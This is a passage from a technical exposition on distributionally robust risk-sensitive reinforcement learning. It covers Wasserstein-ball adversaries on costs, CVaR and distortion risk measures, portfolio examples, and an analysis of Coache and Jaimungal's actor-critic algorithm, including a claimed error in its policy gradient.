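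The one-dimensional ball may contain many distributions that input errors cannot produce. Tam and Pesenti take $h$ to be the sine of one variable, so that $K=1$, and a radius of 3. The one-dimensional adversary can add 3 to every cost, giving values between 2 and 4, but no change in the inputs can make a sine exceed 1. They also derive a smaller ball in which input errors can produce every distribution, with a radius set by the linear part of $h$. Solving the one-dimensional problem over the smaller ball gives a lower bound on the true worst case, and solving it over the larger ball gives an upper bound.

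In the Bellman equation, $h$ is the cost plus the value of the next state, so $K$ depends on the learned value function and on the action. The action can change $K$ considerably even when only the portfolio return matters. With Euclidean distance between return vectors, $K$ is 1 for a portfolio invested in a single stock and $1/\sqrt8\approx0.354$ for an equal split among eight. If the joint distribution of returns may be wrong by 0.1, the one-dimensional radius is 0.1 for the first portfolio and 0.035 for the second. Under CVaR at level 0.9, the adversary then adds 0.316 to the risk of the first portfolio and 0.112 to the risk of the second. An adversary with the same radius for every action adds the same amount to both, which removes this reason to diversify.

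## Why a constant radius can leave the policy unchanged

An adversary that adds the same amount to every action's risk can't change the agent's choice at a single step. Over many steps, the total added can differ between policies, because different policies lead to different states. The total is the same for every policy if the distortion is risk-averse, distance is the only constraint, and the radius and distortion are the same in every state. As Coache and Jaimungal point out, the best policy against the adversary is then also the best policy without one.

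### The proof

Take any policy. Let $V_t^0(s)$ be its ordinary risk from step $t$ onwards, and $V_t^\varepsilon(s)$ its robust risk with radius $\varepsilon$. The claim is that

$$V_t^\varepsilon(s)=V_t^0(s)+(T+1-t)\,\varepsilon\|\gamma\| .$$

The proof runs backwards from the end, where both values are zero. Suppose the claim holds at step $t+1$. The cost-to-go at step $t$ is then $c+V_{t+1}^0(s')+(T-t)\varepsilon\|\gamma\|$. The last term is a known number, the same for every next state, so by cash additivity it comes out of the risk measure unchanged. The adversary's move at step $t$ adds another $\varepsilon\|\gamma\|$, by the closed form for risk-averse distortions:

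$$V_t^\varepsilon(s)=\rho_\gamma\big(c+V_{t+1}^0(s')\big)+(T-t)\,\varepsilon\|\gamma\|+\varepsilon\|\gamma\| .$$

The first term is $V_t^0(s)$, which proves the claim. The total depends only on how many steps remain, so the adversary does not change the difference in value between any two policies.

With 13 steps, a radius of 0.01 and CVaR at level 0.9, each step adds $0.01\cdot\sqrt{10}\approx0.032$, and all 13 add about 0.41. If costs are fractions of the initial wealth, the reported risk rises by 41% of that wealth, but the agent makes the same trades. Fixing the mean lowers the total to 0.39 and also leaves the trades unchanged. The higher reported risk may still help someone decide how much capital to hold against losses.

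The proof needs a fixed number of steps. If a policy could end the episode after five steps, and the recursion stopped there, the adversary would add only 0.16, giving the agent a reason to finish early that is unrelated to its costs. The proof also needs a risk-averse distortion. With the U-shaped weight from the first section and a radius of 0.1, the adversary adds 0.239 to the risk of a sure cost but 0.249 to the risk of a cost spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

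### A radius that varies with the state

Now let the radius $\varepsilon(s)$ depend on the state:

$$V_t(s)=\rho_\gamma\big(c+V_{t+1}(s')\big)+\varepsilon(s)\|\gamma\| .$$

The adversary now has the same effect as an extra cost of $\varepsilon(s)\|\gamma\|$ for each visit to state $s$. Coache and Jaimungal note that one can include this amount in the cost function. An ordinary risk-averse agent trained on the altered costs would learn the same policy.

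In the two-day machine example, the adversary added 1 in every state, and the agent preferred the overhaul to running the machine. Suppose the overhaul uses new parts that have no maintenance records, so the designer triples the radius for an overhauled machine on day 2. The adversary then adds 3 in that state.

| Day-1 action | Risk without an adversary | Risk with equal radii | Risk with a tripled radius after the overhaul |
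|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Overhaul | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The agent now runs the machine. The estimated costs haven't changed, but the agent avoids the state about which the designer knows least.

A varying radius doesn't always change the policy. If the radius depends only on time, for example because it shrinks towards the final period, every policy passes through the same radii, so the same amount is again added to each policy's cost. If the agent's trades don't move prices, the agent can't avoid uncertain price states either, so a radius that depends on prices has no effect when the risk measure is the mean. With CVaR, the agent can offset the extra cost. For example, if the radius is larger after a market fall, the agent has a reason to hold less of the stocks that fall with the market.

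A constant radius can also change the policy if the distortion varies by state. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary adds 0.1 in states where the agent uses the mean and 0.316 where it uses CVaR at level 0.9. The agent therefore has another reason to avoid the states where it uses CVaR.

All of these effects depend on Coache and Jaimungal's choice not to subtract the robust risk of zero. Subtracting it would remove the extra cost of each later state before the agent compares its actions, leaving only the current state's extra cost, which is the same for every action. In the machine example, the agent would again choose the overhaul, despite the tripled radius. A designer who wants the agent to avoid uncertain states must therefore not subtract the risk of zero.

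### Fixing the second moment

The other remedy is to restrict the adversary further, so that the amount it adds depends on the shape of the cost distribution. Suppose an agent that uses CVaR at level 0.9 must choose between a sure cost of 1 and a cost distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The radius is 0.1.

| What the adversary must respect | Risk of the uniform cost | Risk of the sure cost |
|---|---|---|
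| No adversary | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Distance only | 1.266 | 1.316 |
| Distance and mean | 1.250 | 1.300 |
| Distance and second moment | 1.205 | 1.295 |
| Distance, mean and second moment | 1.175 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the uniform cost is better by exactly 0.05. With both moments fixed, the adversary can't change the sure cost, and the agent switches to it. This is an odd choice, because the uniform cost never exceeds 1. It is another case of the monotonicity failure described earlier, so the switch alone does not show that the agent has become more sensible.

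Coache and Jaimungal remark in a footnote that fixing only the second moment also leads to different policies, and that their algorithm is easy to adapt to this case. But the resulting risk measure is not cash additive. A sure cost of 0 has a second moment of 0, so the adversary can't change it and its robust risk is 0. Adding a known cost of 1 raises the robust risk to 1.295 rather than 1. The agent's choices may therefore depend on which cost level the designer sets as zero. The recursion also relies on cash additivity.

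### Doubt about the returns behind the cost

A third option is to place the ball around the joint distribution of the random factors that produce the cost. For a portfolio, these factors are the losses of the individual assets. If $\mathbf X$ is the vector of losses and $w$ is the vector of portfolio weights, the portfolio's cost is $w\cdot\mathbf X$. The adversary may replace $\mathbf X with any $\mathbf Y$ whose distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the distribution of $\mathbf X$, with differences between loss vectors measured by Euclidean length.

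The Lipschitz bound from the previous section applies here with $K=\|w\|_2$, so the distribution of the portfolio's cost stays within $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ of the reference. The adversary can also reach every distribution within that distance. To change the portfolio's cost by an amount $d$, it changes the losses by $d\,w/\|w\|_2^2$, a vector of length $|d|/\|w\|_2$. The ball around the joint distribution thus becomes exactly a one-dimensional ball of radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Liu and colleagues take this projection result, in a more general form, from a 2026 paper by Mao and colleagues. For a risk-averse distortion, the robust risk is

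$$\rho_\gamma(w\cdot\mathbf X)+\varepsilon\|\gamma\|\,\|w\|_2 .$$

The adversary's addition now depends on the action even though $\varepsilon$ is constant.

Consider two uncorrelated assets with normally distributed losses, equal means, and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The mean loss is the same for every portfolio, so it can be set to zero. The CVaR of a standard normal cost at level 0.9 is about 1.755. If $w$ is now the weight on the safer asset, the agent minimises

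$$1.755\sqrt{0.01w^2+0.04(1-w)^2}+3.162\,\varepsilon\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2} .$$

The first square root is smallest at $w=0.8$ and the second at $w=0.5$, so the radius determines where the agent ends up between them:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Weight on the safer asset | Ordinary CVaR | Added by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.157 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.157 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.167 | 0.234 |
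| 1 | 0.52 | 0.191 | 2.239 |
| Towards infinity | Towards 0.50 | Towards 0.196 | Without limit |

With a constant radius on the portfolio's cost itself, the weight would be 0.80 in every row. At a radius of 0.1, the agent lowers the weight from 0.80 to 0.66 because this reduces the amount the adversary adds by 0.027 while raising the agent's ordinary CVaR by only 0.010.

When expected returns differ, the agent also gives up some profit. For uncorrelated assets with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and normally distributed losses with means $\mu_i$, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give

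$$w_i=\frac{(\ell-\mu_i)_+}{\sum_j(\ell-\mu_j)_+},\qquad \sum_j(\ell-\mu_j)_+^2=\big(\sigma\rho_\gamma(N)+\varepsilon\|\gamma\|\big)^2 ,$$

where $N$ is a standard normal cost and the second equation determines $\ell$. A larger radius raises $\ell$, which makes the differences between the means matter less. Suppose $\sigma=0.1$, one asset has an expected return of 10% and the other an expected return of 0. Under CVaR at level 0.9, the weight on the first asset falls from 0.72 without an adversary to 0.57 at a radius of 0.1, and the portfolio's expected return falls from 7.2% to 5.7%.

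The result also depends on how the designer combines errors in different assets into one distance. Each way of measuring the errors has its own way of measuring the weights, called the dual norm. For the first pair of assets at a radius of 0.1, three common choices give three different portfolios:

| Size of an error in the losses | Matching size of the weights | Weight on the safer asset |
|---|---|---|
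| Sum of the errors in the two assets | The larger weight | 0.50 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 0.66 |
| The larger of the two errors | Sum of the weights | 0.80 |

In the last row, the weights sum to 1 for every portfolio without short selling, so the adversary again adds the same amount to all of them. Moving the ball to the returns therefore doesn't guarantee a different policy.

In a sequential problem, a ball around the factors has an advantage over fixed moments because the adversary's permitted set doesn't depend on the values of later states. If a change of policy lowers those values, it lowers the cost-to-go under every permitted distribution of the factors, so it can't raise the robust risk. This preserves the monotonicity that the Bellman equation needs. The exact formula for the addition, however, also requires the cost-to-go to be linear in the factors. It is linear,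 for instance, if an agent invests the same fixed sum at every step and returns are independent over time. The value of the next state is then constant, and the agent repeats the one-step choice each time.

### Equal weights under great doubt

The two-asset result is an instance of a theorem by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012). In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, they showed that for many convex risk measures the best portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. They use the same order $p$ to measure the distance between distributions and the errors across assets. The worst-case risk of a portfolio with weights $w$ is then its ordinary risk plus $C\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$ and $C$ depends on the risk measure. Equal weights minimize $\|w\|_q$ among portfolios whose weights sum to 1, and at a large enough radius this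 advantage outweighs any difference in ordinary risk.

A convex risk measure is the largest of many weighted averages of the cost, each minus a penalty. The proof requires the weights that attain this maximum to have the same size $C$ for every cost. For a risk-averse distortion at order 2, this size is $\|\gamma\|$.

Coache and Jaimungal overlook the need for such a condition when they extend their invariance result to other monotone and cash additive risk measures. The risk measure $\max\{\mathbb{E}[X],\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}(X) - 1\}$ has both properties. A small radius $\varepsilon$ adds only $\varepsilon$ to the risk of a sure cost, but adds $3.16\,\varepsilon$ to the risk of a cost whose CVaR exceeds its mean by more than 1. A constant radius can therefore change which of the two costs the agent prefers.

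Pflug and colleagues tested the convergence on 151 weekly returns of seven indices for stocks, bonds, gold and real estate, from 2007 to 2010. With CVaR and order 1, the best portfolio had exactly equal weights once the radius reached 0.026, well below their theoretical bound of 0.0734. Since order 1 adds up the errors across assets, this radius corresponds to an average error of less than 0.4 percentage points per index per week. With order 2 and a risk measure that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, the weights approached equality quickly but did not seem to reach it at any finite radius.

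They do not recommend equal weights in general. Earlier studies had found equal weights hard to beat, which they take as a sign that the competing models don't describe returns accurately enough. An investor could then improve the model or choose a criterion less sensitive to its errors.

The limit also depends on which portfolios and returns are possible. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves that the portfolio converges to equal weights when returns are unrestricted, or when no asset can lose more than 100% but gains are unbounded. If every asset's return is bounded above and below, a large enough ball contains every possible distribution, and in the worst case each asset earns its lowest possible return. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) shows that the best portfolio then invests only in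 the assets whose lowest possible return is highest. For investors who maximise expected utility, *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (2023) finds that the portfolio approaches the permitted one closest to zero investment. This is the equal split if weights must sum to 1 and distance is Euclidean. If the investor is allowed to keep everything in cash, the limit contains no risky assets.

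Great doubt can even lead an investor to put everything into one asset. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, consider an investor who trusts the estimated distribution of each asset but doesn't know how the assets move together. For CVaR, the worst case is that all assets have their bad outcomes at the same time. The portfolio's risk is then the weighted average of the assets' separate risks, so it is optimal to hold only the best asset. In the example with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the weight on the safer asset rises from 0.80 to 1. If the losses stay jointly normal, a correlation of 0.5 is already enough to produce this result. Pflug and Pohl explain the contrast by noting that an investor can split equally without knowing anything about the assets, but must know their separate distributions to choose one.

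## Learning the robust value and the policy

The worst-case formulas need the whole distribution of the cost-to-go. An agent in training sees only samples from it, often a single next state for each state and action it tries. Coache and Jaimungal therefore use an actor-critic algorithm. One part, the critic, estimates the risk of each action, and the other, the actor, changes the policy to lower that risk. Their Algorithm 1 is written for the adversary that keeps the mean and variance fixed, with a risk-averse distortion. It trains four neural networks:

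| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi$ | State | Action |
| Distribution function $F$ | State, action and a cost $z$ | Probability that the cost-to-go is at most $z$ |
| Mean $\mu$ | State and action | Mean cost-to-go |
| Robust value $Q$ | State and action | Robust risk of the cost-to-go |

The distribution function already determines the mean, but Coache and Jaimungal found that a separate network for the mean gave more stable results.

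### One transition

Each iteration starts with simulated episodes. The policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so the algorithm adds noise to try others. In the portfolio experiment, it initially does this half of the time, by replacing a quarter of the chosen portfolio with a random one. Without noise, the critic would be trained on only one action per state and couldn't estimate how the risk changes with the action.

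Take a state and action whose cost-to-go is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent uses CVaR at level 0.9, and the radius is 0.1. As computed earlier, $\lambda^*\approx19.06$ and $b\approx26.03$. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 0.37 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 0.60. The sampled cost-to-go is $Z=0.37+0.60=0.97$.

The algorithm then looks up the level of this cost in the learned distribution function. If the network is accurate, $U=F(0.97)=0.97$, so the outcome belongs to the worst tenth and has weight $\gamma(U)=10$. The robust value target is

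$$\mu+\frac{\lambda^*(Z-\mu)+\gamma(U)-1}{b}=0.5+\frac{19.06\cdot0.47+10-1}{26.03}\approx1.190 .$$

This is the worst-case quantile function at level $U$, with the sampled cost $Z$ in place of $F^{-1}(U)$. The transition provides the random level $U$, so the algorithm doesn't need to draw another one. The multipliers also depend on the standard deviation of the cost-to-go and its covariance with the weight, both of which can be computed from the distribution function.

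Other transitions from the same state and action give other targets:

| Sampled cost-to-go $Z$ | Weight $\gamma(U)$ | Robust value target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.132 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.89 | 0 | 0.747 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 1.146 |
| 0.97 | 10 | 1.190 |

Small errors in the distribution function matter most near the threshold level of 0.9, where the targets jump by $10/26.03\approx0.384$. If the distribution network estimates a level of 0.89 when the true level is 0.91, the target falls from 1.146 to 0.762.

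Each target is a sample from the worst-case distribution, and the critic must estimate the CVaR of these targets. Here the CVaR, which is the robust value, is 1.175, the average of the highest tenth of targets. A critic trained to predict the average target, as in ordinary Q-learning, would learn 0.5. This would remove the risk aversion and also the adversary's influence, because the adversary can't change the mean.

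Reading the level from $F$ also assumes that the cost-to-go varies continuously. For the machine in the first section, $F(0)=0.8$, and CVaR at level 0.8 gives a weight of 5 to levels of 0.8 and above. The target is then 10 even when the machine survives. Drawing the level at random between 0 and 0.8 when the machine survives fixes this.

### Learning a distribution from single outcomes

Coache and Jaimungal train the distribution network with the continuous ranked probability score,

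$$S(F,z)=\int\big(F(y)-\mathbf 1_{\{z\le y\}}\big)^2dy ,$$

where $F$ is the forecast and $z$ is the outcome. With hindsight, the perfect forecast would have been a step from 0 to 1 at $z$. The score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and this step, so lower scores are better.

When costs are uniform on $[0,1]$, a cost falls at or below the threshold $y=0.3$ with probability 0.3. A forecast of $p$ for that probability has an expected squared error of $0.3(1-p)^2+0.7p^2$, which is smallest at $p=0.3$. The same reasoning applies at every threshold, so the true distribution function has the lowest expected score. For uniform costs it scores 1/6 on average, while a forecast that the cost will certainly be 0.5 scores 1/4.

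The algorithm approximates the integral with a sum over a grid of costs (501 points in the experiment) and averages that sum over many transitions. The network can learn from single outcomes because it shares its parameters across similar states and actions. Coache and Jaimungal keep the network's output from falling as $z$ rises by restricting the weights through which $z$ passes to nonnegative values and using increasing activation functions.

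### Why the critic learns value-at-risk and CVaR together

A scoring function does for a single statistic what the ranked probability score does for a whole distribution. It is strictly consistent if the true value of the statistic, and no other estimate, has the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a statistic elicitable if it has such a function. The mean is elicitable through the squared error. The $\alpha$-quantile is elicitable through

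$$S(a,z)=\big(\mathbf 1_{\{z\le a\}}-\alpha\big)(a-z).$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, an estimate that is too low by 1 scores 0.9, while one that is too high by 1 scores only 0.1. The balance is best when nine tenths of the outcomes lie below the estimate. (Coache and Jaimungal print the indicator the wrong way round here, which leaves the score without a minimum, but their score for CVaR is correct.)

CVaR has no strictly consistent scoring function of its own. At level 0.8, a sure cost of 10 has a CVaR of 10, and so does a cost that is 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Any such scoring function would have to give the estimate 10 the lowest expected score for both. If a fair coin decides which of the two costs is incurred, the expected score of each estimate is the average of its expected scores for the two costs, so 10 would still have the lowest. But the CVaR is now 12.5, because the worst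 fifth of outcomes consists of a cost of 20 with probability 0.05 and a cost of 10 with probability 0.15.

The difficulty disappears once the quantile is known, because CVaR is then an ordinary mean. Define

$$H(a_1,z)=a_1+\frac{(z-a_1)_+}{1-\alpha}.$$

The expected value of $H$ is smallest when $a_1$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, and the smallest value is the CVaR. Coache and Jaimungal's score for an estimated quantile $a_1$ and an estimated CVaR $a_2$ can be rearranged as

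$$S(a_1,a_2,z)=\log\frac{a_2+m}{z+m}+\frac{H(a_1,z)-a_2}{a_2+m},$$

where the constant $m$ is large enough to keep $a_2+m$ and $z+m$ positive. Its expected slope in $a_2$ is $(\mathbb E[H]-a_2)$ divided by $(a_2+m)^2$, with the sign reversed. Lowering the score therefore moves $a_2$ towards the mean of $H$, while $a_1$ moves towards the quantile that makes this mean a CVaR.

Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) had already used such scores to train value networks, without an adversary, in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures For Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They considered dynamic spectral risk measures, which apply a risk-averse distortion at every step. The robust algorithm uses the same method but replaces the sampled costs-to-go with the adversary's targets.

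For CVaR, the critic consists of two networks. One outputs the quantile and the other a nonnegative excess, so their sum, the CVaR, is never below the quantile. The U-shaped weight from the first section requires four estimates: two quantiles, the average below the lower one, and the average above the upper one. Because that weight isn't risk-averse, its targets also require isotonic projection.

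The adversary makes the quantile ambiguous. In the uniform example, the worst-case distribution has a gap between 0.755 and 1.139 at exactly level 0.9, so every number in the gap is a valid 0.9-quantile, and the quantile network can converge to any of them. This doesn't affect the robust value, because the expected value of $H$ is 1.175 throughout the gap.

Another option is to learn the whole quantile function and integrate it against the distortion weight. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a quantile network alongside a policy network and a value network. They compute the risk as a numerical sum over quantile levels, so the same program can handle value-at-risk and other distortions without a new scoring function for each. Their method has no adversary. In the robust problem, a learned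 quantile function could supply the mean, variance and covariance in the worst-case formula, which would give the robust value without sampled targets. Errors in the learned distribution would directly affect that value.

### Slowly updated copies

The critic's targets change with each update, because $Z$ includes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. The distribution network adds a second difficulty, because its levels $U$ are uniform between 0 and 1 only if the network models the same costs-to-go that the algorithm is sampling.

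Suppose a critic update raises all next-state values by 0.05, while the distribution network is still fitted to costs between 0 and 1. The network then assigns levels of at least 0.9 to 15% of the outcomes instead of 10%, so too many outcomes receive the tail weight.

Coache and Jaimungal reduce both problems with target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the four networks. The algorithm uses them to compute the robust value targets. After each iteration, it moves each copy's parameters 0.8% of the way towards those of the current network. If the current network stopped changing, the copy would need about 86 iterations to close half the gap. The levels are exactly uniform only if the copied distribution function fits the copied values exactly, although Coache and Jaimungal write that the copies ensure uniform levels.

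### Projection at every transition

When the adversary has only a distance limit and the distortion is risk-averse, the target is $Z+\varepsilon\gamma(U)/\|\gamma\|$. In the example, this gives $0.97+0.316=1.286$. If the weight decreases anywhere, the algorithm must, for every transition, evaluate the learned distribution function on its grid, invert it to obtain quantiles, and search for the multiplier by repeated isotonic projection.

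In the portfolio experiment, a batch of 128 episodes with 12 periods each contains 1,536 transitions. The critic processes up to five batches per iteration, which requires up to 7,680 searches. If each search halves its range ten times, one iteration would require up to about 77,000 projections, and the experiment's 500,000 iterations would require up to about 38 billion.

### Testing the policy gradient

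With the critic fixed, the actor changes the policy parameters $\phi$ to lower the robust value. Theorem 3.6 gives the direction as

$$\nabla_\phi V_t(s)=\nabla_\phi\pi(s)\left(\nabla_aQ_t(s,a)-\frac{b-\lambda^*}{b}\,\mathbb E\left[\big((b-\lambda^*)(Z-\mu)+1\big)\frac{\nabla_aF(Z\,|\,s,a)}{f(Z\,|\,s,a)}\right]\right),$$

evaluated at $a=\pi(s)$, where $f$ is the density of the cost-to-go. The first term is the slope of the robust value in the action. The second is a correction for the adversary, in which the fraction measures how fast the quantile at $Z$'s level falls as the action increases.

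A one-period problem, which is not from Coache and Jaimungal's paper, shows that the correction should not be there. Let the cost be $a+X$, where $a$ is the action and $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The value of the policy is $Q$ at the chosen action. By cash additivity, $Q=a+1.175$, so its derivative in $a$ is 1.

In the printed formula, increasing $a$ shifts the whole distribution to the right. The numerator of the fraction is therefore $-1$ and the density is 1. Since $Z-\mu$ averages zero, the expectation is $-1$, and the expression in the large brackets becomes

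$$1+\frac{b-\lambda^*}{b}=1+\frac{6.97}{26.03}\approx1.27 .$$

The extra 0.27 comes from double counting. The full derivative of $Q$ already includes the effect of the constraints on the adversary, but the proof also adds the derivatives of the constraint terms, computed with the multipliers held constant. These terms stay at zero when everything adjusts to the new action, so they should add nothing.

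The envelope theorem, which the proof cites, instead lets one differentiate the Lagrangian while holding both the adversary's choice and the multipliers fixed. With $Z^*$ for the robust value target, this gives

$$\nabla_aQ=\mathbb E\left[\big(1+(b-\lambda^*)(Z-\mu)+\lambda^*(Z^*-Z)\big)\,\nabla_aF^{-1}(U)\right].$$

In the test, $Z^*$ and $Z$ have the same mean, so the result is 1. The actor can use either this expression or the slope of the learned $Q$, but should not add a further correction.

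The size of the error depends on the radius and on what the action changes. Besides the shift, consider an action that stretches the cost around its mean, so that the cost is $0.5+a(X-0.5)$, with the derivative taken at $a=1$:

| Radius | Shift, correct | Shift, printed | Stretch, correct | Stretch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.485 | 0.640 |
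| 0.2 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.624 | 1.083 |
| 0.283 and above | 1 | 2 | 0.866 | 1.732 |

From saturation onwards, the printed gradient is exactly twice the correct one. At smaller radii, it also changes the direction of the update, because it gives spread too much weight relative to the mean. In this example, the distortion is about 4% at a radius of 0.1 and 6% at 0.2, so most of the error affects only the length of the step. Algorithm 1 uses the Adam optimiser, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor has little effect. A policy that trades mean against spread could still settle on a slightly wrong action.

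The simplest remedy is to drop the second term, which leaves the deterministic policy gradient that Silver and colleagues published in 2014. Coache and Jaimungal recover this rule in the limit of zero radius, but it should apply at every radius. However, the rule takes the values of later states as given, so it can't fix the failure of the Bellman equation under the fixed-moment adversary.

The test concerns the April 2025 text. An index of economics papers lists a September 2025 revision by Coache and Jaimungal, and the *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science* published the article in 2026. Their code is public, so anyone who wants to use the method can run the same one-period test on it.

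Dropping the second term also removes a division by the estimated density, which can be unstable where outcomes are rare. Jiang and colleagues study this problem for distortion risk measures without an adversary. If one estimates the numerator and the density separately from finite samples, their ratio is biased. Instead, Jiang and colleagues keep a running estimate $D$ of each quantile's gradient and repeatedly change it by a small multiple of

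$$-\widehat{\nabla F}-\hat f D ,$$

where the hats denote sample estimates. The average change is zero when $D=-\nabla F/f$, so $D$ approaches the ratio although the method never divides. Two further recursions update the quantiles and the decision.

Their second method avoids the density by integrating over costs instead of levels:

$$\nabla_a\rho_\gamma(F)=-\int\gamma\big(F(y)\big)\nabla_aF(y)\,dy .$$

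The second method requires a smooth distortion function but converges faster, at a rate of $k^{-2/3}$ after $k$ iterations, compared with $k^{-4/7}$ for the first. A hybrid uses the first method near jumps of the distortion function and the second elsewhere.

### Training time and guarantees

The networks in the portfolio experiment are small by current standards. All their hidden layers have 32 units:

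| Network | Hidden layers | Learning rate at the start | Passes per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5 | 0.000003 | 1 |
| Robust value | 6 | 0.0005 | Up to 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 0.0005 | Up to 5 |
| Distribution function | 8, of which 4 have positive weights | 0.0005 | Up to 5 |

The policy learns much more slowly than the critic because each policy update makes the critic's estimates outdated. Training took 500,000 iterations, or about 24 hours on a Canadian research cluster.

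Coache and Jaimungal also timed the algorithm on a single Tesla T4 graphics processor. With eight assets, 12 periods and batches of 128 episodes, ten iterations took 2.02 seconds. Halving the number of assets reduced this only to 1.90 seconds. Going from 6 to 48 periods raised the time from 1.61 to 4.49 seconds. But longer problems also need more iterations for the same precision, so total computing time grows faster than these timings do. Memory for computing gradients was the main bottleneck.

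An iteration takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for an update of Jaimungal and colleagues' trained adversary. But their one-period portfolio problem needed only about 50 updates, so their total training time was shorter.

Coache and Jaimungal prove two approximation theorems. With the policy and the other networks held fixed, a sufficiently large network can approximate the mean cost-to-go to any accuracy, uniformly over states and actions. The same is true of the robust value. The proof for the robust value works backwards from the final period and uses the fact that, for a monotone and cash additive risk measure, an error of at most $e$ in the next period's values changes the current value by at most $e$.

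As shown earlier, the fixed-moment adversary breaks monotonicity, and this step of the proof fails too. Suppose every next value is 0, but the network outputs either 0 or a small number $e$, with equal probability. With a radius of 0.1 and CVaR at level 0.9, the robust risk of the true values is 0. The robust risk of the network's outputs is the saturated risk, $e/2+3e/2=2e$, which is twice the largest error in those outputs.

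The theorem can still be proved. The factor that multiplies $\nabla_aF^{-1}(U)$ in the corrected gradient has a root mean square of at most $\|\gamma\|$, which is about 3.16 here, so an error can grow by at most this factor per step. Sufficiently accurate networks therefore still exist for any fixed number of steps, but they may have to be far more accurate in the late periods than the original proof suggests.

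Neither theorem covers the distribution network, which supplies the levels and the multipliers. Coache and Jaimungal explain that its output must be monotone in the cost but not in the state or action, which makes a uniform approximation result hard to prove. They conjecture that such a result holds.

The theorems also don't show that training finds the networks they prove exist. Coache and Jaimungal list convergence to the true dynamic risk and to the best policy as open problems. A designer can repeat the training from different starting points and compare the resulting policies, but the runs could agree and still share an error, such as a wrong gradient formula.

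Proofs of convergence exist for simpler problems. In *Policy Gradient Methods For Distortion Risk Measures*, Vijayan and Prashanth (2021) apply the distortion once to the total reward of an episode and prove convergence to an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero but the policy may not be the best one. Jiang and colleagues also prove convergence for a risk measure applied once. They use their method to train a deep network for managing inventories, but the convergence rates they state are for the underlying stochastic approximation methods. In *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2026) also apply the risk measure once, and they train agents both through interaction and from fixed datasets.

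Guarantees for risk measures applied at every step can weaken quickly as the number of steps grows. *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation* gives a bound of order $H^2N^H\sqrt K$ for a form of Q-learning, where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the size of a mini-batch and $K$ is the number of episodes. For $N=2$ and $H=12$, the factor $N^H$ is 4,096.

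## Adversaries that change transitions or probabilities instead

Coache and Jaimungal's adversary changes the costs of outcomes. Most other adversaries in reinforcement learning change the probabilities of outcomes or interfere with the environment that produces them. The two kinds are closely related, because every risk-averse distortion risk measure equals the worst expected cost that an adversary can cause by changing probabilities within a fixed set.

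### Reweighting outcomes and moving them

In the first section, the machine's CVaR of 10 was also its mean cost under an adversary that could multiply any probability by up to five. A similar equality, called the dual representation, holds for every risk-averse distortion:

$$\rho_\gamma(F)=\max_Q\ \mathbb E_Q[Z]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q(A)\le\int_{1-P(A)}^1\gamma(u)\,du\quad\text{for every event }A .$$

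Here $P(A)$ is the reference probability of the event and $Q(A)$ is its probability after reweighting. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the limit on $Q(A)$ is the smaller of $P(A)/(1-\alpha)$ and 1. The risk measure given by the U-shaped weight can't be written as the largest of several expected costs, because such a maximum is always convex and this risk measure isn't.

The robust version therefore stacks two adversaries. One moves the costs within the radius, and the other reweights the probabilities. Take a cost of 0, 1, 4 or 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, CVaR at level 0.8, and a radius of $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$:

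| Adversary | Costs | Probabilities | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 4, 10 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Moves costs | 0.447, 1.447, 4.447, 10.447 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.147 |
| Reweights | 0, 1, 4, 10 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |
| Both | 0, 1, 5, 11 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 |

Moving costs raises the expected cost by 0.447 on its own, but by 1 when combined with reweighting. The distance weights each move by its reference probability, so raising the two highest costs by 1 uses a distance of $\sqrt{0.2}$. After reweighting, those two costs have a total probability of 1, so the expected cost also rises by 1. This increase is $\sqrt5$ times the increase from moving costs alone, and $\sqrt5$ is $\|\gamma\|$.

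### One budget for a whole path

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the reweighting adversary to a sequence of decisions. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, and the product of its multipliers along any path may not exceed a budget $\eta$. The largest expected total cost then equals the CVaR of the total cost at level $1-1/\eta$. (The multipliers may have to depend on the costs so far, so the state must record them.)

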